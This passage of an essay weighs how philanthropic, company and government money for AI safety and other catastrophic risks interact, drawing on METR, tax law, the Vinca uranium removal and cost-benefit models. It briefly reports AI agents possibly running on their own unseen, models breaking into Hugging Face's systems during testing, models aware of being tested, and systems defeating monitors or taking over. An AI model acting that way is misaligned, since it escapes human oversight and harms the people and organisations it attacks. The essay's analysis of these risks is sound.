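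### What companies and philanthropists add

Companies control the models that safety researchers most need to study. METR is a nonprofit that tests whether AI developers could lose control of their systems. Its first Frontier Risk Report, published in 2026, concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without people knowing. For the report, METR used the companies' most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR could not have bought this access on the open market, however much money donors gave it.

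An AI company may be able to provide access to its models at very little cash cost, so its safety budget can be a poor guide to how much it contributes. The company can also withdraw access that it gives voluntarily. Its owners want a return, and its rivals may release their models before it does if it stops to investigate a problem.

Philanthropists can pay for work with no obvious customer. Coefficient Giving supported Redwood Research, which did early work on keeping AI systems safe even if they try to get around safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute now does similar work. Coefficient Giving also funds Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress that companies have little commercial reason to produce. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

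Funders with this freedom can still choose badly. Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to recognise that better AI models had made technical safety research more valuable. The separate AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of it. When a field depends on one or two large donors, their mistakes can leave good work without money for years, just as a government's can.

### Who may pay for advocacy in the US

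US tax law makes it harder for many philanthropists than for companies to pay for lobbying, even though philanthropists often regard advocacy as work they have to fund themselves.

Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code covers public charities and private foundations, the latter usually funded by one family or company. Donors can deduct gifts to either from their taxable income. The code bans both from campaigning for or against candidates for public office (quoted in the law article *Nonprofit Legislative Speech*, 2012).

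A public charity may lobby for or against legislation as long as this isn't a substantial part of its work. Because that test is vague, the charity can choose a numerical limit instead. This limit starts at 20% of the first $500,000 that the charity spends on its work, plus 15% of the next $500,000 (Political Law Briefing, 2026), so a charity that spends $1 million can spend $175,000 of it on lobbying. The limit never exceeds $1 million, according to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, so a charity that spends $100 million can spend at most 1% of it on lobbying under this option.

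The law puts a 20% tax on private foundations' lobbying spending, so a foundation that spends $1 million on lobbying owes a further $200,000. A manager who knowingly agreed to the spending can owe another 5%, according to Tax Notes' *Sec. 4945 Taxes on taxable expenditures*. The IRS makes an exception for nonpartisan analysis, study and research. A foundation can therefore fund a study of whether governments should license AI models, but it can't pay someone to press senators to vote for a licensing bill without owing the tax. It can also give general support to a public charity that does some lobbying, provided it doesn't earmark the money for lobbying.

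Groups under section 501(c)(4), known as social welfare organisations, can lobby without a dollar limit and do some election work, as long as it isn't their main activity. Donors can't deduct gifts to them as charitable contributions. If a donor saves 35 cents in tax on each dollar she gives to charity, a $1 million gift to a charity costs her $650,000, while the same gift to a 501(c)(4) group costs her the full $1 million. The group would have to achieve about 1.5 times as much as the charity with each dollar it receives to be equally good value to her.

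While the donor still owns her money, she can choose between the two and pay the extra cost. Once she has put it in a private foundation, she can no longer simply move it into a lobbying campaign. Philanthropic money is therefore not fully interchangeable, even when the same person decides where it goes.

### Anthropic's $40 million for policy advocacy

Anthropic gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group that campaigns for AI safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). The money came from the company's budget, and Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, called it policy spending rather than charity. So philanthropists are not the only ones who will fund advocacy for AI regulation.

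Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Only the first of Anthropic's gifts had arrived by then, so more than $60 million came from other donors. The group doesn't publish a list of donors, but says they include employees of other AI companies.

Anthropic let the group use its gifts for public education and policy but not to influence elections. This condition may restrict the group less than it appears to, because if the group had already planned to spend $40 million on education, the gifts would free that much of its other money for elections. The group's affiliates do take part in elections. In February one spent $450,000 to support Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who favours AI safety rules, after a group backed by AI billionaires had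 spent $1.1 million attacking him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to an affiliated group that can spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

Supporters of the distinct-roles view can reply that companies will pay only for advocacy that suits them. Anthropic's policy proposals weaken this reply. They include civil penalties and a way for governments to slow or block the release of dangerous models, which could both hurt Anthropic. But they also include tighter controls on chip exports and on the copying of American models, which would mostly hurt its foreign competitors. A company could sincerely want all of these and still refuse to fund a campaign to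 stop AI development.

But philanthropists may refuse to fund that campaign too. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of turning her group down to serve Anthropic's interests, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Neither source is neutral, since Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder and rejected Elmore's group. Whatever the reason for the decision, a foundation won't necessarily fund a group that no company would.

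### When the donor's name matters

A stronger version of the distinct-roles view is based on who the donor is rather than what the donor funds. Coefficient Giving makes this point when it says that money is "less fungible in policy work". A Republican senator may ignore a report from a group that relies on a Facebook founder's fortune, and Good Ventures, which gives away such a fortune, can't fix this by giving the group more money.

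When a group limits the share of its income that can come from Good Ventures, each outside dollar it raises lets it accept more from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving calls this an implicit match, and has sometimes offered formal one-to-one matches as well. If the limit is half, each outside dollar lets the group accept another dollar from Good Ventures, and if the limit is a third, another 50 cents.

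This match is worth less than it sounds, because Good Ventures could have spent its dollar elsewhere. Suppose its marginal grant in AI safety achieves 1 unit per dollar, while the policy group achieves v units. An outside donor's dollar achieves v units directly and moves a Good Ventures dollar from work worth 1 to work worth v. The total effect is:

v + (v − 1) = 2v − 1

If v is 1, the match adds nothing. If v is 1.5, the outside dollar achieves 2 units, and if v is 3, it achieves 5. Coefficient Giving claims that outside donors can do 2 to 5 times as well as Good Ventures' marginal grant. For the match alone to explain this, the groups at their limits would have to do work that is 1.5 to 3 times as valuable per dollar as that grant. That is possible, since Good Ventures can't fund them further until others do. Grants that Good Ventures chooses not to make could also explain part of the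 gap.

Coefficient Giving, which wants to advise more donors, published the range without the calculations behind it. But it sees many proposals that Good Ventures turns down, so it is better placed than most to judge them. Its claim would be much easier to assess if it published a list of past recommendations, with estimates made before each grant and the results afterwards.

Money from some sources can make a project worse. METR publishes assessments of AI companies, and readers would have reason to doubt them if those companies funded it. METR now accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading developers. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier written that it was open to gifts from individual employees, provided they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR told Transformer in March 2026 that it took no money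 from the companies or their executives, and that in practice it was usually stricter than its rules required.

The risk reduction from one more company dollar, R_f, could be negative for this use. A $1 million donation from OpenAI might pay for several good researchers but make METR's publications about OpenAI less credible. METR has still raised money without such gifts. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months.

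METR is not fully independent of companies, however. They give it free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a lot, and it needs their permission to study unreleased ones. It also takes money from the UK's AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR therefore relies on philanthropic money for much of its independence and on companies for access, so it is a much better example of funders' distinct roles than advocacy is.

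### The uranium at Vinca

The clearest example supporting the distinct-roles view comes from nuclear security. In 2001 the Vinca Institute, a research centre outside Belgrade, had 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in unused fuel. The US government said this was enough for two and a half bombs. Unused fuel is only slightly radioactive, so thieves could have handled it without serious harm. In *Project Vinca*, Bleek (2003) used interviews with officials to reconstruct how three governments and a private organisation moved the uranium to Russia in August 2002.

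The Americans wanted to remove the unused fuel, but the Yugoslavs wouldn't give it up without help with 2.4 tons of highly radioactive spent fuel at the same site. In July 2001, Debra Cagan, the US State Department official who had started the project, asked the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) to put $5 million towards the clean-up. Nunn and the media owner Ted Turner had founded NTI earlier that year to reduce nuclear, biological and chemical threats.

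Cagan wanted an answer within a week. NTI's leaders held a conference call, and Turner first asked why the government couldn't pay. Nunn explained what Cagan had told them about the law, and Turner agreed to help.

Some State Department officials wanted to leave NTI out. In February 2002 US negotiators went to Belgrade with an offer of $700,000 for the unused fuel and orders not to discuss a wider package. They left after two days without a deal. Laura Holgate of NTI arrived within days and promised NTI's support in person, and the Yugoslavs agreed in principle.

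The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI Commits $5 Million To Help Secure Vulnerable Nuclear Weapons Material* (2002) put the commitment at "up to $5 million", so the sum was a maximum. Kerr (2002), in *International Operation Removes Uranium From Serbia*, reported that the State Department contributed about $2 million to the project. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which managed the clean-up, added about $2 million. A year after the uranium left, the agency had spent only about $500,000 of its own and NTI's money, so the promise to pay secured the deal long before most of the money was spent.

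The legal reason is much less certain. The State Department said in August 2002 that the US government lacked the authority to pay for the clean-up, and according to Kerr, NTI gave the same explanation. But officials later told Bleek that the department's fund for unusual weapons problems could be spent despite any other provision of law. They had doubted whether their superiors and Congress would accept a clean-up as a proper use of a small fund, and they didn't want the US to take responsibility for other countries' spent fuel. One official told Bleek that the government could "absolutely" have paid, but probably not quickly enough.

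So NTI probably contributed speed and freedom from precedent, rather than something the US government could never legally have bought. NTI also could not have done the job alone. Russia had to accept the uranium, and Yugoslavia used 1,200 armed guards, rooftop snipers and two decoy convoys to get it to the airport.

Governments later took over much of the work that NTI had made possible. By 2006 the US Department of Energy was also funding the clean-up, according to Scoop, and a programme run by the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) later helped remove all the spent fuel. The NNSA also built rapid-response teams for such operations, according to its *Nuclear & Radiological Material Removal*. Just after the 2002 operation, *A Nuclear Weapon Just Waiting to Happen*, in the Los Angeles Times, proposed a dedicated programme of perhaps $50 million a year. By 2013 the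 government's programme had a budget of $466 million, according to Bellona.

In 2001, $5 million from NTI helped make possible an operation that the government couldn't complete on its own terms. In 2013, another $5 million for the same kind of work would have added about 1% to a government budget. Within a decade, governments may routinely fund a task that only philanthropists can fund today, especially if the first attempt succeeds.

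### How other spending changes the value of a donation

The Vinca deal needed both the government's diplomacy and NTI's promise, so more of one could have made the other more valuable. A formula from economics can represent this and the opposite case, in which the two kinds of funding simply replace each other:

E = (a·p^r + (1 − a)·G^r)^(1/r)

risk reduction = ln E

Here p is philanthropic spending, G is spending by everyone else, and E is the effective effort they produce together. The weight of philanthropy is a, which lies between 0 and 1, and r describes how easily one kind of spending replaces the other. At r = 1 they replace each other perfectly, and replacement gets harder as r falls. Economists call this a constant-elasticity formula because the ease of replacement, 1/(1 − r), stays the same however much each side spends. The logarithm adds diminishing returns.

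The value of one more philanthropic dollar is then:

a·p^(r − 1) / (a·p^r + (1 − a)·G^r)

If a is 0.5 and p is 1, this simplifies to 1/(1 + G^r). Suppose governments and companies double their spending from 9 to 18 while philanthropists still spend 1:

| r | Value of the next philanthropic dollar at G = 9 | Value at G = 18 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.053 | −47% |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.191 | −24% |
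| Approaching 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | None |
| −1 | 0.900 | 0.947 | +5% |

When r = 1, this is the pooled view with logarithmic returns, and only total spending matters. As r approaches 0, risk reduction becomes a·ln(p) + (1 − a)·ln(G). The value of another philanthropic dollar then depends only on p, as it did when philanthropy had its own pool in the dispute over nuclear money. More spending by others makes philanthropy more valuable only when r is below 0.

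At r = 0.5 the funders have partly different abilities, but the value of a donation still falls by 24% when others double their spending. Supporters of the distinct-roles view therefore can't show that a larger government budget makes a foundation's grants more valuable just by showing that the foundation can do some things better than the government. They also need to show that this advantage is strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns.

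The rise at r = −1 is only 5% because philanthropy is already the main shortage. If other spending had started at 1 and doubled to 2, the value of the next philanthropic dollar would have risen by a third. The table's last column also greatly understates the difference between the views. At G = 9, another philanthropic dollar is worth nine times as much at r = −1 as at r = 1. If spending were equal, with p and G both 1, it would be worth 0.5 in every row.

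The value of r can vary widely within a single risk, so a donor should estimate it for the specific work she wants to fund and the time she would fund it. In 2001 the State Department was unwilling to make the promise that NTI made, so r for that deal was probably well below 0. For removing nuclear material in 2013, when the government had its own staff and budget, r may have been close to 1.

### Tasks that several kinds of funder already pay for

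The main problem with this view is that more than one kind of funder keeps paying for tasks that supposedly only one can fund. Companies pay for advocacy. The UK government tests AI models and also funds METR to test them. Large developers will have to pay for compliance audits in Illinois from 2028. According to Transformer, Epoch AI accepts money from both foundations and large AI companies. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, has had support from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI also gave it access to ChatGPT and Codex in 2026, a gift that MATS's *Financial Transparency* values at $120,000.

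Supporters can answer that these funders aren't buying quite the same thing. A trainee can't pay rent with a company's gift of software access. An auditor chosen and paid by a company may be more reluctant to criticise it than METR, so the Illinois audits might not replace METR's work even if they cover some of the same questions.

This answer is often right, but it makes the claim much narrower. Philanthropists are not the only funders of evaluation, but there is good reason to look for money from outside AI companies, because no AI company should pay the people who judge whether its models are safe. That money could come from a government, although money for a campaign to change that government's own policy probably couldn't.

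A donor therefore needs to know whether someone else would have funded the project in time and on terms that kept it useful. Knowing that philanthropists usually fund that type of work helps her little. If OpenAI would otherwise have paid for the extra training places that foundations funded at MATS, then the foundations saved OpenAI money, however distinctive their role seemed.

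## The view that philanthropy pays for safety work companies would fund anyway

Supporters of the replacement view think donors to AI safety often save companies money, because much safety work is good for business. Unsafe models drive away customers, attract lawsuits and regulators, and can be expensive to fix. Anthropic warned in a stock-market filing published in October 2026 that it might discover a model's unexpected abilities only after release, and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

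### Where a company stops spending

A company that wants to maximise profit spends on safety until the last dollar earns as much as it would elsewhere in the business, because otherwise it could earn more by moving money into or out of safety.

Suppose the first dollar spent on one kind of safety work prevents $50 of expected harm to the world, and this value halves with every $100 million spent. A company that bears 10% of the harm saves $5 with its first dollar. If it earns $1.25 from each dollar spent on building better models, it will spend $200 million on this safety work, because at that point another dollar of safety work also saves it $1.25.

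Now suppose a donor pays for $50 million of the same work and gives the company the results. The company needs to spend only $150 million to reach the same point, so it cuts its own spending by $50 million and the total stays at $200 million. Donors could give up to $200 million without raising the total.

Philanthropy can also displace safety spending by a company that cares about more than profit. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and its *2026 Public Benefit Report* lists solving the technical problems of AI safety as the first of five aims. Such a company might spend $300 million where a purely commercial one would spend $200 million. But if it only wants the work to get done, it has the same reason as the donors in Warr's theorem to spend less when someone else pays.

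When a donor funds safety work similar to a company's, the company cuts its own spending only if it had planned to do that work and trusts the donor's results enough to use them. If only 60% of the donor's $50 million buys work that the company would have paid for, the company cuts $30 million and total spending rises by $20 million. Outside research can even lead a company to spend more. If a donor pays for a cheaper way to catch misbehaving AI agents, the company may decide to monitor far more of its agents.

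If a donor's funding gets a study done six months before the company would have done it, the protection comes six months earlier, even if the company saves the full cost. The supporters' advice is therefore strongest for work that a company would probably produce within a couple of months anyway.

The argument also assumes that the company knows what its last safety dollar earns. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, according to a report on a draft of its IPO filing (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). A company that can't measure these returns might set its safety budget by habit or by looking at its rivals. It would then have little reason to cut the budget just because a donor had published something useful.

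A company could spend the money it saves on building more powerful models faster, but this risk is small. Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips in the coming years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Saving $50 million on safety work would let it increase that spending by about 0.01%.

Public research also has the advantage that every company can use it. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million to develop. Two leading companies would each develop it privately, and three smaller ones would do without it. If a donor develops and publishes it instead, the two leaders save $20 million, so total spending falls by $10 million, and five companies have the safeguard instead of two. Whether this is worth the donor's $10 million depends on how dangerous the smaller companies' models are and whether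 those companies use the safeguard.

### When preventing a failure also prevents the response

A gift can lose much of its effect even if no company was going to do the same work. Supporters of the replacement view say that visible failures worry companies, governments and the public more, which leads to more safety work. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. Supporters think this gave companies a much stronger commercial reason to spend on safety. They argue that when safety work, including work funded by a gift, reduces the number of failures, people worry less and effort falls again.

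Suppose each $10 million of safety work prevents one visible failure a year, and each failure leads companies and governments to spend another $40 million. If a donor adds $10 million, total spending eventually rises by only $2 million. That extra $2 million prevents a fifth of a failure a year, so companies and governments spend $8 million less.

If b is the number of failures that a unit of spending prevents and c is the extra spending that each failure causes, the share of the gift that remains is:

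1 / (1 + b × c)

In units of $10 million, b is 1 and c is 4, so a fifth of the gift remains. If the work doesn't affect how many failures people see, b is 0 and the whole gift remains. This could be true of research on how to control systems far more capable than today's, or on how to check whether countries are obeying an AI treaty.

Some supporters go further and suggest that preventing small failures could be slightly harmful, because a large but contained failure might persuade governments to agree on a treaty. On this view, companies should have controls ready for AI systems that could otherwise take over the world, but using them on less capable systems might hide useful warnings. However, nobody knows when systems will become that capable, and a company that switches on its controls too late may not get another chance, because a failure by then could be a takeover.

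Failures also cause direct harm. If a donor's grant prevents a cyberattack on a hospital, the patients are better off even if safety budgets later fall slightly. A donor who cares only about extinction might give this little weight, but most people wouldn't.

Nobody can count on a useful response either. If only one failure in four leads to another $40 million, the average response is $10 million, and half of the donor's gift remains instead of a fifth. Public reactions to the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents were mixed. The UK government promised its AI Security Institute more money, but in the US, Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* described Congress as eager to act but failing to. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that in September President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

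Even a large response could go to the wrong work. People react to the failures they see, and the most dangerous systems may be good at hiding theirs. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic warned investors that its models' potential awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. Companies could respond to a scandal by training models to behave well in tests, which would reduce visible failures much more than the danger.

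Donors who accept the thermostat argument can pay for tests that reveal dangerous behaviour under safe conditions and publish the results. This gives governments some of the warning that an accident would, without the damage, although a laboratory result will probably frighten them less than a real break-in.

### How much everyone else would want to spend

The company in the earlier example stopped spending at $200 million, when its last dollar still prevented $12.50 of harm to the world. More spending would be worthwhile for the world until the total reached about $560 million, when the last dollar would prevent only $1 of harm.

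For AI as a whole, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimated how much people should spend to lower the chance of human extinction. In his model, a typical person divides her income between consumption, c, and reducing the risk, x. The risk strikes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. If she survives, she enjoys the rest of her life, which has value V. She should keep spending until the benefit of another dollar equals the pleasure she gives up by not consuming it:

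u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the value of one more dollar of consumption. On the right, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, so −δ′(x) is how much one more dollar reduces it, and β discounts the value of future life. If s is the share of her income that she spends on reducing the risk, the same condition becomes:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

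Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first used cautious numbers, with an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. US agencies value an average American life at about $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. Multiplying 0.01, 1% and 180 gives 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of its income to reduce the risk.

Jones's full model allows for diminishing returns. Its main case assumes that extinction has a 1% chance if nobody spends anything, and that spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The main case gives no weight to future generations. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. At his figure of about $85,000 of GDP per American, that is roughly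 $13,400 per person each year.

The answer changes a lot with the inputs:

| Change to the main case | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| The danger is 20 years away instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

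Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, mostly because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. For example, if the initial risk in the main case were 0.1%, people should spend nothing.

Effectiveness is the weakest input, because Jones had no data on how much risk a dollar spent on AI safety removes. His quick estimate used 0.01, while effectiveness in the main case comes out at 0.275, which explains most of the rise from 1.8% to 15.8%. The model also takes AI development as given, so people can't choose to slow it down instead. Treating 15.8% as a budget would be a mistake, but even 1% of GDP would be $850 per American per year, while all philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024 came to roughly $2 per American at most.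 Unless spending works much worse than Jones assumed, current funding is far too low.

A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has a much weaker financial reason to prevent extinction than Jones's typical person. Anthropic was seeking a $2 trillion valuation in September 2026. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so the company's financial stake in preventing their deaths is about 0.06% of the total, even before counting anyone outside the US. Its owners and staff also want to stay alive, which could lead them to spend more than profit alone would justify, but each can hope that someone else will pay.

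For the same reason, some safety work has no company funder. Suppose another kind of safety work also prevents $50 of harm with its first dollar, but the company bears only 1% of that harm. The dollar earns the company 50 cents, less than the $1.25 it could earn elsewhere, so the company spends nothing and a donor has no company money to displace. If returns halve with every $100 million as before, her $50 million prevents about $2.1 billion of expected harm, compared with none if the company had cut its spending in response. Jones raised the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, which would be another way to fund this work.

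### What companies disclose about their safety spending

The replacement view is strongest where companies already spend a lot, but even the draft filing that Wang and Soni described included no figure for Anthropic's safety research. Anthropic did say that it had to divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives a partial measure of how much safety work the company funds itself. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*. For research done by AI, the share was 12%. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it classed work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability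 equally.

Computing power is an imperfect measure of safety spending, as Anthropic acknowledged, because some safety research depends more on people than on computers (Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*). A company can also choose which week to sample.

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion in 2025 on computing power to train and run its models, according to the Los Angeles Times. If half of that went to research, and 6% of that half went to safety, its safety computing came to about $220 million. This is a guess that combines a share from 2026 with a bill from 2025, and it leaves out salaries. But it suggests that one company's safety computing could equal 30% to 50% of all philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024. Donors could therefore fund a great deal of commercially useful safety work before a company had no safety spending of its own left to cut in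 response.

Without staff and budget figures, outsiders have to estimate companies' safety work indirectly. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke tried to estimate the safety share of companies' published research from their blog posts. One reader pointed out that this method probably missed much of Anthropic's safety work, because the company publishes many of those posts on a separate site. Finke thought that academic papers, weighted by the effort behind them, would be a better measure. That measure would still leave out unpublished work.

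OpenAI's failure to keep a promise about computing power is a reason to doubt that companies will fund the work that matters most for preventing catastrophes. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI, which means getting systems far more capable than people to do what people intend. It set up a team called Superalignment to solve the problem within four years. The team didn't receive the promised share, and OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 after the team's two leaders left.

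OpenAI had promised the computing power to the problem rather than to the team, so it technically still had until mid-2027 to keep its promise. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company now has ten times as much, the pledge amounts to 2% of its current total.

OpenAI kept other safety teams working on current products and near-term dangers. The replacement view would predict this, since customers notice when a current product misbehaves but can't yet buy a superintelligent one. It would have been a mistake for a donor to stop funding superintelligence research in 2023 because OpenAI had promised to pay for it.

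### What companies did after the Hugging Face break-in

If visible failures lead companies to act, the Hugging Face break-in should have changed their behavior. Ghaffary reported that OpenAI paused some training after it discovered that its models were responsible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the break-in "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", according to Transformer. In late September, OpenAI also held back a new model that had done badly in safety tests.

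Anthropic announced that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

These actions support the claim that failures change companies' behaviour, but they are weaker evidence about how much companies spend on safety. A pause can cost a company a lot without funding any safety research, and a signature costs almost nothing. Anthropic's 6% figure comes from the month of the break-in, so it can't show whether the share rose afterwards. Anthropic has said it will publish such measures regularly. If the share rises after serious incidents and falls back in quiet periods, that would be good evidence for the thermostat argument.

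Competition limits how much any company will do for safety. Wang and Soni noted that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after its chief executive called for slower development. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concluded from the public filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, and that it was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares has a reason to reassure investors, so Anthropic may have understated in the filing what it would do in an emergency.

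The same filing suggests that time, rather than money, can limit safety work. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledged new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. By thezvi's count, the company had $131 billion on hand. If it skips a test because a rival is about to release a model, a donor can't fix that by paying for the test.

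### Which work the argument discounts

The replacement view gives donors good reason to avoid routine work on current products, such as training chatbots to refuse dangerous requests or checking a new model for obvious faults. Companies need this work to sell their models, and they can pay for it.

Companies also have a growing commercial reason to monitor AI agents. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform. It screened every action before the agents carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A company that relies on agents this heavily has to monitor them for its own protection. The commercial need was much smaller when Redwood Research began its work on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, so a grant that was hard to replace then might be easy to replace now. Companies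 remain less likely to recoup the cost of research on what to do when a capable system deliberately tries to defeat its monitors.

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, gave similar advice to governments and other public-interest funders. They pointed out that aligning AI systems with people's intentions has commercial as well as safety value, and recommended supporting the alignment work that specifically reduces accidents or misuse. Whether a project reduces these risks is a better test than whether it is called safety work, although many projects have both commercial and safety value.

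The argument barely applies to ambitious research on future systems, because companies can't expect to profit from it soon. It also barely applies to independent evaluation, since METR's work loses much of its value if the companies it judges pay for it. Writing for the OpenAI Foundation in *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba said that companies invest heavily in the safety of their models, but that society also needs independent evaluators and public ways to verify that models are safe in use. He also wrote that large companies can pay to defend their own computer systems, while poorer but important organisations will struggle to do so. The foundation has some interest in presenting company spending as substantial, because its wealth comes from OpenAI.

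As in the dispute over nuclear funding, safety research isn't necessarily valuable just because companies don't fund it, since they also decline to fund research with no realistic chance of success.

Policy advocacy is a partial exception. A donor who funds a campaign that companies dislike is unlikely to be replacing company money, but the companies may respond by lobbying harder against it. This would weaken the campaign, although it would also cost the companies money, and they might struggle to persuade a public that distrusts them.

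## The view that philanthropy matters mainly by moving government money

A campaign that withstands the companies' lobbying can redirect far more money than it cost. In 2019 the US government spent about $3 billion on biosecurity, at least four times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024. Supporters of the leverage view therefore want donors to consider how a grant will affect what governments spend and do before they consider what it will buy directly.

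This makes sense only if governments ought to spend more and won't do so unprompted.

### What the usual cost-benefit test would justify

When a US agency proposes a major regulation, it has to compare its costs with its benefits. The agency values a lower chance of death at what citizens would pay for it themselves. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the same test to preventing disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people.

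They take their risk figures mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord. He estimated a 10% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe in the next century, meaning one that permanently destroys humanity's potential, and a 3% chance that engineered pandemics will. He put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one of these disasters is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85% per decade.

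Shulman and Thornley then add up the cost of a ten-year package of measures:

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| The Biden administration's 2023 plan against biological threats, extended from five years to ten | $176.4 billion |
| A national network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| More staff and money for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
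| Measures against nuclear war, such as taking missiles off high alert | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | Up to $10 billion |

The total is $319.6 billion, rounded up to $400 billion. AI accounts for more than half of the estimated risk but only about 3% of the cost. Even so, $1 billion a year for AI would be about 100 times CAISI's budget.

They assume that the package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so a disaster that killed 5 billion would kill at least five in nine Americans if everyone faced the same danger. For 330 million Americans, the benefit is:

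expected lives saved = 0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 181,500

value at $7 million per life ≈ $1.27 trillion

value after discounting ≈ $646 billion

These choices are cautious. The Department of Transportation uses $7 million as its lowest value for a life. The last step assumes that the government pays the whole cost at the start, gets no benefit until the end of the decade, and discounts that benefit by 7% a year. The benefit is still about 1.6 times the cost. Roughly 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if the analysis ignores future generations and foreigners.

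Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, which they say raises the ratio above 5 (their figures imply about 8). If the government also uses the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the ratio is over 20.

### How much depends on the risk estimates

Critics have mainly disputed the risk figures. The essay series *Exaggerating the risks* argues that several leading estimates of existential risk look too high, and one essay examines Ord's views on biological risk. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Ord said his numbers were meant to show "the right order of magnitude". He told readers not to treat them as precise.

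A cost-benefit test needs more accuracy than that, because a tenfold error can reverse the result. If the true risk is 0.185% per decade, the package has to remove about a third of it to cover its cost under the cautious assumptions, or about 13% with the higher value of life and the lower discount rate. With Ord's figures, removing 3.3% or 1.3%, respectively, would be enough.

The effect of the package is even less certain than the risk. Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1-point figure with a thought experiment rather than evidence about wastewater monitoring or AI research. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That may well be true, but a finance ministry would want stronger evidence before spending $400 billion.

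The pandemic measures have a much firmer justification. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the US $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have struck about once a century, or a chance of about 1% a year. Reducing that chance by a fifth is worth 0.2% × $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures' annual cost of about $30 billion. Someone who rejects every estimate of extinction risk can still accept this argument if they believe the measures would prevent a fifth of such pandemics.

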